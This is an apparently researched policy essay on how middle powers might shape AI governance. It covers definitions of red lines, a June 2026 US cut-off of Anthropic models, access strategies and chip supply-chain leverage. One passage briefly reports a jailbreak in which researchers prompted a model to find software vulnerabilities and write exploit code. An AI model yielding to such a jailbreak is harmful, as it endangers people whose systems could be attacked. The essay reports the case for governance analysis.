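# How middle powers might shape AI governance, and the prospects for shared international red lines

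## What are middle powers, and what is a red line?

A middle power is a state that ranks below the great powers but can still influence what other states do. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually means influential countries other than the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, whose companies build most of the world's most capable models. A red line, in AI governance, is a use, ability or behaviour of AI that the parties to an agreement promise never to allow, whatever its benefits.

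These models pose risks well beyond the countries that build them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children. A developer's choice of training data and safety training determines whether its model can produce them, and if it can, people can produce them wherever the model is available. Most governments can neither license nor tax that developer. One proposed remedy is an international agreement on a few things that no developer or user may do. Its chances depend largely on whether states that build no such models can help bring it about.

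A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Some lawmakers identify such models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 uses the term "frontier model" only for those above 10^26. A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its output. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download. Other people can then run and retrain the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

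### Rank, conduct and self-description

Canadian officials brought the term "middle power" into modern diplomacy in the 1940s, during the negotiations that created the United Nations. According to *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023), Canada and Australia wanted a say in the post-war order and argued that moderately powerful states deserved formal recognition. Their bid for representation on the Security Council failed, but the term remained in use, and scholars have disagreed ever since about which states it covers.

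From the late 1960s, many scholars ranked states by material strength, using measures such as economic output, military spending and population. Robertson and Carr show that scholars who used this method kept choosing their middle powers on other grounds, despite its apparent objectivity. Canada and Australia usually come between eighth and fifteenth on such lists, far above the middle of 195 states. Russia, Brazil and Iran had the 11th, 12th and 18th largest economies in 2022, but hardly anyone in this literature calls them middle powers.

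In 1993, Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal proposed defining middle powers by their conduct instead. On their account, a middle power works through international institutions, builds coalitions around particular issues and seeks outcomes that benefit everyone. Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries were the model cases, and peacekeeping was a typical issue. Robertson and Carr report that this behavioural definition is still the most popular. Its weakness is circularity. If a state counts as a middle power because it builds coalitions, its status as a middle power cannot explain or predict its coalition-building. Andrew Carr made this criticism in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?*. Higgott (2026) has since conceded that middle powers were never as cooperative as the model suggested, and that many other states seek compromise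 too.

Other scholars count a country as a middle power if its government calls it one. Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia took up the label together in 2013, when they formed MIKTA after being left out of larger groups. *Rethinking middle powers as a category of practice* examines how Canada and Australia used the label in the 1940s to claim status, since a government that calls its country a middle power is also declaring that it is not a small one. Self-description gives a clear list, but Carr worries that a label any government can give itself is little help in predicting what that government will do.

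Robertson and Carr tested the concept of a middle power by examining the foreign policy of six states over two decades. Canada and the five MIKTA members (Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia) all call themselves middle powers, and scholars accept them as such. Middle power theory assumes that these states look outward, work through multilateral bodies and behave as good international citizens. Robertson and Carr found that the theory no longer helped to distinguish the six from other states or to interpret their actions, and they advised scholars to stop using it.

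Higgott is more forgiving of the term, which he thinks still describes states that side with Washington on one issue and deal with Beijing on another. Australia, Japan and South Korea cultivate trade with China while relying on the United States for security. Politicians still use the term too, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, set off a revival of it with a speech at Davos in January 2026. But middle powers hedge differently from issue to issue, so we cannot tell from the label alone whether a government would sign a ban on some use of AI, still less whether it would defend the ban under American pressure.

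### Middle powers in AI

Writers on AI have mostly avoided this dispute by defining middle powers according to their position in the industry. Anton Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* uses the term for "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, applies it to countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern AI. Schwab and colleagues drop the requirement of wealth and include jurisdictions that currently host no frontier developer but carry weight through their markets, regional influence or regulation.

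France and Canada are borderline cases under that last definition. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put the training compute of those models below 10^26 operations, the Californian threshold that Schwab and colleagues use as their test. Both countries therefore qualified as middle powers on 30 July 2026, the study's cut-off date. Because the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, one large training run could take France out of the group even if Mistral still trailed the leading American companies. France was never an obvious middle power by the older measure of material rank, since it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council.

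The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Schwab and colleagues count the country as a middle power, which is right if "the developer" means the parent company in California, but not if it means the laboratory itself. In practice, British law applies to the staff and offices in London, while the parent makes the final decisions about a model. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* also counts Britain as a middle power, as the first among equals.

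In the same essay, Leicht suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a rough proxy for the group. He evidently uses the term more broadly than that, because he credits the United Arab Emirates, which is not a G20 member, with the only serious AI diplomacy that any middle power had managed by the time he wrote. The Emirates had the money to buy advanced chips and the energy to run them, and it negotiated a change in American export rules so that it could buy them. Leicht also names India, a G20 member whose income per head is far below that of Germany or Japan. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) places India with South Korea and Singapore among the "technological swing states", which have both the technical capacity and enough freedom of manoeuvre to mediate between the United States and China.

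Kenya fails Leicht's test under any interpretation, but Schwab and colleagues include it because Kenyan lawmakers are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. Their bill was still in committee in July 2026.

A drawback of this inclusive definition is that it depends almost entirely on a judgment about how much influence is enough, because almost no country hosts a frontier developer. According to Chatham House, a state's economic size, armed forces and diplomatic reach still matter for AI, but it can also gain standing from chip manufacturing, cheap energy or leadership in regulation. The wider definition is still better for a study of AI rules because it groups states by the problem they share, which is how to govern models that foreign companies built. On that basis, a middle power is a state or bloc (such as the European Union) that hosts no frontier developer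 but has enough market, industrial, diplomatic or regional influence to affect how companies build and sell AI or how governments regulate it.

### Red lines and their varieties

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of AI red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. In 2025, scientists, former politicians and campaigners appealed to governments in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which applies the term to AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". People use the term more loosely than that, for rules that bind different actors and take effect at different times.

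Lawmakers can ban the same danger, such as AI cyberattacks, in at least three ways. A use-based prohibition forbids people to attack computer systems with AI. A capability-based prohibition forbids developers to build or release a system that could carry out such attacks. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, signed by scientists at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), takes this form when it says that no system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses. An outcome-based prohibition forbids causing the losses, whatever the system's design or the user's intention. As Schwab and colleagues point out, the choice determines when anyone can enforce the rule. Evaluators can test for a capability before release, but regulators can usually act against a forbidden use only after it happens. A ban on outcomes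 relies on people reporting the harm and on courts assigning liability.

Bans can also be absolute or conditional. An absolute ban has no exceptions, whereas a conditional one lifts if the developer or user meets certain requirements. Under the Global Call's wording, only an absolute ban is a red line. Governments have been less strict. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying levels of risk that developers must not cross without effective mitigation, so a developer with good enough safeguards may go ahead. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, also distinguishes red lines from moratoriums. A moratorium suspends the use of a technology while people debate its effects and work out whether safeguards would be adequate, so the technology may return.

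A rule can be clear in principle but give inspectors nothing to measure. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts "self-replication", an identifiable event in which a system copies itself without human approval, with "power-seeking", which is harder to pin to a specific event. It is unclear, for example, whether power-seeking includes giving a persuasive answer or requesting more computing power to finish a harmless task. The article recommends setting one boundary for plainly acceptable behaviour and another for plainly unacceptable behaviour, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) proposes using reports of real incidents to refine the lines further.

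A threshold replaces such judgements with a measurable level at which the duty or ban begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above fixed limits, and notes that numerical caps are common in international agreements because they avoid disputes over what words mean. But a number may track the danger badly, because a developer who finds a more efficient training method can reach the same ability with less compute and stay under the cap. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the looser its connection to the broad risk that worries people. Drafters who want a rule that inspectors can apply will have to accept some mismatch between the rule and the risk.

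A red line may or may not have legal force. Binding law, or hard law, consists of statutes, regulations and treaties in force that create legal duties. Soft law is everything that governments and other bodies issue without that force, such as guidance, codes of practice and declarations. ARTICLE 19 thinks that legislation draws a red line most clearly. But whether a rule is binding doesn't reliably predict whether companies will follow it. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an instruction. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's non-binding note on AI risks its licence.

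### Nuclear launch, face scraping and pathogens

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is use-based because it limits what commanders may delegate to a machine, whether the machine runs a crude program or a frontier model. The Global Call's version is absolute and needs no numerical threshold, but it also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", and someone would have to decide whether that includes software that only ranks options for a human officer. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, but they did so in political statements, so the commitment is soft law.

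Untargeted scraping of faces means gathering people's pictures in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build a database for face recognition. The European Union forbids it in Article 5 of its AI Act. This prohibition is also use-based, since face-recognition software itself stays legal. It is binding, and it is absolute within the Act's scope, which excludes military and national-security systems. The Act doesn't set a threshold number of faces here either, so a regulator has to decide when a collection of images is "untargeted".

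The pathogen case is much harder to define. A ban on models that can materially help someone make a biological weapon is capability-based, and it needs a threshold because even a biology textbook helps a little. The World Economic Forum (2025) observes that whether advice on such weapons is effective depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. An explanation that adds nothing for a trained virologist may give a novice information they lacked.

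*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* instead proposes a behavioural rule: a system must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, including requests disguised to get past its safeguards. This rule is easier to test, but a model could pass the test and still have the dangerous knowledge. That matters most for models with open weights, since anyone who downloads one can try to retrain it until it stops refusing. AI companies have so far handled the danger with their own conditional, voluntary rules. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, companies name capability levels in their safety frameworks that would trigger stronger security or a pause in deployment, but describe most of those levels in words, without numbers.

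## What do middle powers want from AI, and which strategies are open to them?

### The June 2026 cut-off

On Friday 12 June 2026, the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, released three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that several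 accounts call this the first export control on particular AI models, as opposed to chips.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that those models could do them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, Washington cut its allies off from a model because of abilities they could get from a Chinese one.

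Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and on 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same weeks. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, only to customers the government had cleared, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI described this "limited preview" as a response to a government request, and the restriction did not single out foreigners. By 7 July the administration had approved a general launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI set it for 9 July.

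The restrictions did little practical harm, because each lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. But foreign governments worried that Washington could impose them overnight and without giving detailed reasons. Earlier cooperation had not protected these governments. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), points out that Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else.

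Two days later, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney responded mildly, saying that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Others were angrier. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that an American "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and called on Europe to build its own capacity for frontier research.

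### Access and protection

Middle powers want their companies, hospitals and ministries to be able to use the best models, and they want protection from the harm those models can do. Anton Leicht, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, predicted that most countries would by default get all of the risks and very few of the benefits.

The two aims are compatible in principle. French President Emmanuel Macron expressed both at the G7 summit in Evian a few days after the order. According to Newsday, he said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the potential danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". In practice, however, a government that wants access has several reasons to keep quiet about limits.

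One obstacle to middle powers pressing for red lines is the fear of offending the United States, which supplies advanced models. Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to these models. Before the talks, The National (2026) wrote that the Europeans would probably avoid the dispute over Anthropic and lobby for trusted status instead. A government hoping to join is unlikely to begin by demanding that the United States forbid its companies to build certain systems. The United States has also linked AI to unrelated disputes. Leicht recalls that American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a British-American technology deal in December 2025. They could also bring a partner's position on red lines into such talks.

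Access is also partly a means of protection. Leicht argues in his roadmap that middle powers' safety from AI-powered threats depends on foreign defensive capabilities. Anthropic, for example, shares Mythos with trusted organisations so that they can strengthen their defences. A ministry that wants Mythos to protect its country's banks and power grids will hesitate to support a ban on building models with such skills, even though it needs protection from the same skills in the wrong hands.

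Some officials also suspect that talk of danger is an excuse for excluding their countries. The French council complained that a resurgent "existential risk" narrative was being used to justify locking down the most advanced models, at the expense of competition and open-source AI. The June order gave some support to this suspicion because it cited national security but applied only to foreigners. A rule against anyone releasing a model with certain hacking abilities would protect France, whereas a rule that only Americans may use such a model would deprive French defenders of it and leave them exposed to anyone who stole or copied it. Middle powers therefore have good reason to insist that limits apply equally to everyone, but Washington will be much less willing to agree to this than to add them to a list of partners.

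### Carnegie's four worlds

How much a country should give up for access depends on how good the alternatives are. Winter-Levy and his co-authors reduce the problem to two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which measures how far the leading models outperform open-source models and other inexpensive substitutes. Progress may be fast or slow and the premium large or small, which gives four possible worlds.

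In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. More computing power brings dramatic gains, and the leading companies learn to protect their methods and prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. American export controls preserve the country's lead in chips, so Chinese models fall further behind. The United States then has the motive and the means to ration its best systems. Allied governments might get tiered access, but the public would get very little. For some middle powers, the best strategy in this world is to control something the American AI industry needs, such as a step in chip production, and use it to secure continued access.

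A world of slow progress and a large premium on having the best models could be called "Tiered Access". A country without those models would fall behind slowly and have time to negotiate. Long contracts and shared security standards would be worth the trouble, because their terms would not be out of date within months.

If progress is fast but the premium on having the best model is small, nearly everyone can soon get something close to it. The difficulty is then changing companies, schools and public administration quickly enough, which is presumably why Carnegie calls this world "Transform or Die". Protection would be hardest here, because dangerous abilities would spread as fast as useful ones and there would be no small group of suppliers to regulate.

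"Adopt for Advantage" is the calmest of the four, with slow progress and a small premium. Models become a commodity, and countries gain by using them well. A government that had spent heavily on its own frontier model would have wasted most of the money.

The premium also affects the prospects for red lines. When it is large, a red line only has to bind a few developers, but middle powers depend so heavily on those developers that they may not dare to press for one. When it is small, middle powers can press for one freely, but it is harder to enforce because it has to bind many more developers and users.

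It is unclear which world we are in. Kimi could reproduce what Fable did in the Amazon report, which suggests a small premium for that kind of work. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The premium evidently varies by task, and it may be largest for the abilities that governments most want to control. Winter-Levy and his co-authors add that the two variables are not fully independent and the world may move from one quadrant to another.

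They advise governments to look for strategies that work in several scenarios and to keep their options open where the right choice is unclear. Leverage over supply chains fits this advice best because it is valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones. But they warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how much they would matter.

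### Building at home

Many governments have responded to dependence on foreign AI by pursuing "sovereign AI". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. It recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Chatham House regards some reliance on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable whichever approach a country takes.

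Some governments are more ambitious. South Korea's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning that no critical part of the country's AI systems would depend on a foreign company or government. The sums governments have announced vary enormously, though they also measure different things. Most of the figures in the table come from Chatham House. The Canadian figure comes from the 2024 federal budget, and the European one from the European Commission's February 2025 announcement of its InvestAI programme.

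| Government | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $75 billion | Investment in sovereign AI, announced in June 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | $200 billion | Commitment to invest in AI infrastructure |
| Saudi Arabia | At least $20 billion | Investment that the national strategy aims to attract |
| Germany | €5 billion | Federal package on AI |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | Public money for computing infrastructure and access to it |
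| European Union | €200 billion | Public and private investment that the Commission hopes to mobilise, including €20 billion for very large computing sites |

By comparison, Stargate, a single American project to build data centres, has an announced budget of $500 billion.

Spending on domestic AI has some benefits. Indonesia, Spain and Switzerland have developed models that work in local languages, and Switzerland's Apertus is fully open, so outsiders can inspect it. Domestic computing also reduces the risk of American authorities obtaining a country's data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can compel US-based companies to hand over data stored abroad. A Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that such demands put Canada's control over its own data at risk.

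None of these models could have replaced Fable in June, and Chatham House considers a fully home-grown capability unrealistic for Britain on both economic and practical grounds. But it argues that middle powers don't need to compete across the whole field. A model that handles benefit claims in Catalan or Thai does not have to be the best in the world, and a country that trains models at all will have people who understand what frontier systems can do and what dangers they pose.

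Those people could make their government a better-informed negotiator over red lines. But a national AI company can give its government a reason to oppose limits. Mistral, the leading French developer, has criticised what it calls a "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human reasoning. France also wants to be an AI "powerhouse". A government with that ambition may see a capability threshold as an obstacle to its industry, even if no French model is close to crossing it.

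### Putting deployment first

A cheaper strategy is to adopt models built by others and focus on using them well. This requires training and reorganisation, and a government can start immediately. Singapore, India, Indonesia and Thailand already treat AI mainly as a way to improve public services. Even China, which can compete at the frontier, appears to prioritise spreading less advanced AI through everyday life.

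The more thoroughly a country adopts foreign AI, however, the more it loses if the supplier withdraws. A tax authority that had rebuilt its procedures around Fable over three years would find it much harder to go back to an older model than an office that had used Fable for three days. A partial remedy is to design public systems so that staff can replace one model with another, and to keep a weaker open-weight model in reserve. This works well if the premium is small. If it is large, the reserve model will keep the office running but do the work noticeably worse.

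Deploying AI gives a country more say over how people use it but little influence over what developers build. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that countries without frontier developers matter greatly to how advanced AI affects people's lives. Regulators who have seen AI fail in their own hospitals and courts will also be better able to write use-based prohibitions, but they will learn less from that experience about whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

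### Trading for access

Countries can also offer the leading AI companies something in return for access to their models. Leicht prefers a deal he calls "compute-for-access". AI companies are short of computing power to serve their customers, so a middle power would help one of them build a large data centre. In return, the company would promise to release its models in that country at the same time and on the same terms as in the United States. The company or its partners would pay for most of the construction, while the host would provide power, land and fast permits. Leicht thinks a country that can deliver a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could make such a deal.

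Leicht would rather middle powers negotiate with companies than with the American government, which may reopen a deal whenever it wants something else. If Washington later restricted foreign access, a company with contracts and expensive data centres in Norway or Britain would have a strong incentive to lobby for an exemption. But no existing deal guarantees access. The United Arab Emirates will host the first international Stargate site, with one gigawatt of capacity, but Leicht says the country struggled even to get permission to import the chips and was in no position to ask for more.

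Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, objected that a contract with Anthropic would be worthless if the government overruled the company. Leicht replied that such deals are meant to insure against commercial disadvantage, not security emergencies. A model too dangerous for foreign customers would probably also be too dangerous for ordinary American ones. He called the Fable episode a "red herring" because no market had the model, so the terms were still equal.

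This underestimates the June order, which applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A company that verified its users' nationality could have complied by serving only Americans. When the government began to relax the restrictions on Mythos 5, it restored access to American organisations first. Leicht's guarantee might still be useful in a commercial dispute, but the June order suggests that a government can also discriminate against foreigners on security grounds.

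Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a larger bargain on similar lines. It argues that the United States needs its allies' help because it is unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first. It says countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should give that help and make sure they receive frontier AI and military technology in return. Forethought concedes that securing the technology is hard, because it isn't clear what Britain could do if the United States took the help and then refused access.

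Alignment of this kind may get a country's views heard in Washington, as Britain's role in testing Fable shows. But a country that has committed to helping one side win a race is badly placed to ask both sides to stop at an agreed line. China in particular would have little reason to see its proposals as neutral.

### A joint frontier model

The most ambitious way out of dependence is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. In the same interview, Leicht estimated that this would cost around $500 billion over four years. He has in mind a coalition of European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea that would pool money, researchers, computing power and influence over supply chains. He argues that it should start as large as possible, and not with grants to existing institutions.

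Leicht acknowledges that finance ministers would have to pay for a speculative project with no clear business case or obvious customers, and that the United States might press them to abandon it. He doubts that any treasury would gladly pay its share at present.

Leicht argues that $500 billion is not an absurd sum for such a group. It comes to $125 billion a year over four years, and South Korea's announced $75 billion would cover 15 per cent of the total, if the country were willing to spend it that way. More importantly, he thinks a frontier model is the only strategy that protects a country if the frontier matters as much as some people expect. Each of the others is a bet that the United States will remain reliable, that cheap models will keep up, or that the profits will come from using AI rather than building it. This argument is convincing only for someone who already expects Chokepoint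 World. In the two worlds with a small premium, the coalition would spend $500 billion to build something that others could soon get cheaply. It would also have to wait four years for the model, which is a long time if progress is fast.

Reed suggested a more modest alternative, an open model that stays a few months behind the best American one. Leicht thinks this would fail for several reasons. If the coalition developed everything independently, it would spend almost as much as the leaders and have a worse product to sell. If it relied on copying the leaders' models, it would need the very access it fears losing. Americans would also object that each dangerous ability would reach terrorists and hostile states within months. Middle powers should worry about this too, since they want protection from the same threats.

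A joint model would give the coalition much more influence over rules, because its members would have their own frontier laboratory to regulate and something to concede in negotiations with the leading AI powers. But they would also become a third competitor in the race, with half a trillion dollars at stake and a reason to resist any limit imposed before they had caught up. This conflicts directly with another proposed coalition, in which middle powers would combine to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

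Middle powers can also pool resources on a smaller scale. Chatham House mentions OpenEuroLLM, a European effort to build open multilingual models, and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages, as examples of regional cooperation. Partners can share the cost of data, computing or safety testing without agreeing on a single enormous project. These arrangements are easier to start and to leave, though they will not produce a substitute for Mythos. Shared testing could also give several governments common evidence about a model's dangers, which they would need before agreeing on a threshold.

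### Hedging and brokerage

A hedging country uses AI from several suppliers so that none of them can force concessions by threatening to cut it off. This costs little compared with building a frontier model, although the country must maintain more than one system. Saudi Arabia is the clearest example among the states Chatham House describes. Its state-owned company HUMAIN is investing in Arabic models, while Huawei Cloud, a Chinese supplier, supports the government's computing.

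A country that uses a Chinese supplier can lose its American ones. Leicht expects Washington to set security standards for foreign companies that want models like Mythos, and says these will "inevitably" cover ties to China. Reed recalled a *Wired* report that linked the June order partly to SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos that the administration alleged had such ties. Anthropic's account mentions only the jailbreak. If *Wired* was right, one company's suspected ties contributed to a worldwide cut-off. A country can reduce this danger by keeping Chinese systems away from sensitive work, or by hedging with its own models and those of countries other than China, which would still satisfy Carney's rule that "it is never a good idea to have one option."

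Brokerage, the role Tran sees for the "technological swing states", is more active than hedging. It costs little money, but it depends on trust, which takes years to build and can be lost quickly. South Korea, for example, relies on the United States for its security, so Beijing may doubt its neutrality. A broker also has to avoid embarrassing either side, which makes it a poor advocate for strict limits. However, the limits it does propose are more likely to be acceptable to both leading powers. Of these strategies, brokerage bears most directly on shared red lines but does the least to secure access to models.

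The best-known political case for acting together is Carney's speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He said that the old international order had ruptured and that middle powers had to combine, because countries excluded from negotiations would be exploited by those taking part. He argued that countries negotiating alone with a great power do so from weakness and end up competing with their neighbours to be the most accommodating. He also said that investing in resilience together would cost less than each country trying to protect itself separately. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud-computing companies.

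Carney's speech does not specify what the countries should do together. They could pool their money for a model, bargain jointly for access or propose common limits. The Evian summit five months later gave them an early opportunity to act together. According to Stargardter, the G7 leaders pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, but the specific scheme they discussed concerned access. That scheme could still strengthen the middle powers' bargaining position if they negotiated its terms as a group, but if each sought access separately, they would be doing what Carney had warned against.

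## What leverage do middle powers hold over the United States and China?

The United States and China both depend on middle powers for much of the equipment that makes AI chips. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend this kind of leverage above all others. The Netherlands probably has more of it than any other middle power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Yet the Dutch have won few concessions from Washington with this leverage.

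### Hubs and the governments that control them

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how ordinary commerce gives some governments the power to coerce others. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because these are often more useful. A payment system, for example, is more useful when everyone else is on it. Over time a few nodes become hubs that the rest can hardly avoid. Companies build these hubs for efficiency or profit, but governments can later use them for other purposes.

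A government can use a hub to watch what other countries are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or to cut them off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Either way, it needs jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give orders there. SWIFT, the messaging system that some 11,000 financial institutions used for payments in 2016, has its headquarters near Brussels. But the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. The United States could collect huge amounts of internet data from American companies, but it had no legal means of making them shut other countries out.

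Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the European Union and increasingly China could benefit much from such power, though other states might cause disruption. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, sets three conditions for a middle power to use it in bargaining. The leading power must have no easy substitute for what the middle power supplies. Cutting off the supply must hurt the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation long enough to matter.

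### From silicon to an AI chip

Chipmakers start with a thin disc of very pure silicon, called a wafer. China produces more raw silicon than any other country, but Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon it uses, according to the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026).

A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer, which is coated with light-sensitive chemicals called photoresist. After washing and etching the wafer, the chipmaker repeats the process for the next layer. Finer patterns require shorter wavelengths of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips, use 13.5 nanometres. Dylan reports that ASML makes all the world's EUV machines and competes only with Nikon of Japan in DUV immersion.

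ASML depends on a few suppliers. In an EUV machine, a laser strikes 50,000 droplets of tin a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, so that they emit EUV light. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build this light source, and it needs lasers from the German company Trumpf. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Germany or the United States could therefore stop the production of new EUV machines as effectively as the Netherlands could.

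Japanese companies supply most of the world's advanced photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat wafers, etch them and deposit new layers. Japan could disrupt most advanced chip factories by withholding these products. But American companies also make etching and deposition machines, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges that Chinese ones meet or nearly meet the standard for advanced chips. Japan's photoresist therefore probably gives it more leverage over both countries than its etching and deposition machines do.

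An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. South Korea could cause a severe shortage, although the United States has its own supplier, Micron.

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, including those Nvidia designs for AI. Taiwan could therefore damage American AI companies faster than any other middle power could, by withholding finished chips. But it is also the least likely to do so, because it relies on American weapons and support against China.

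### If the Netherlands withheld its machines

Suppose the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting EUV machines to win a concession from Washington. The ban would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, because they make most of the chips that American AI companies buy. Without the roughly 70 EUV machines that ASML produces each year, they would have to postpone their expansion, but their existing machines and the chips already in data centres would keep running. American developers' computing power would probably grow more slowly over the next year or two, and they would keep the models they already had.

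Withdrawing maintenance would have a faster effect. ASML keeps staff at its customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect advanced tools in Chinese factories to fail within a year if foreign companies stop servicing them. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because ASML's field engineers in China are mostly local people whom the factories could hire, and unauthorised dealers already sell spare parts. Factories in Taiwan could presumably hire local engineers too. Even a complete withdrawal would therefore probably take months to seriously reduce the supply of AI chips.

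Washington could respond much sooner. It could ban Cymer from exporting light sources from San Diego, or use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. ASML would find it very hard to escape this rule, because it builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and uses chips designed with American software. The United States could also pressure the Netherlands through finance or military protection.

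The Dutch would lose heavily from such a dispute. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML had sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects about 20 per cent of this year's sales to come from China, so an embargo on customers outside China would threaten most of the remaining 80 per cent. It would also hurt other European companies, because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union.

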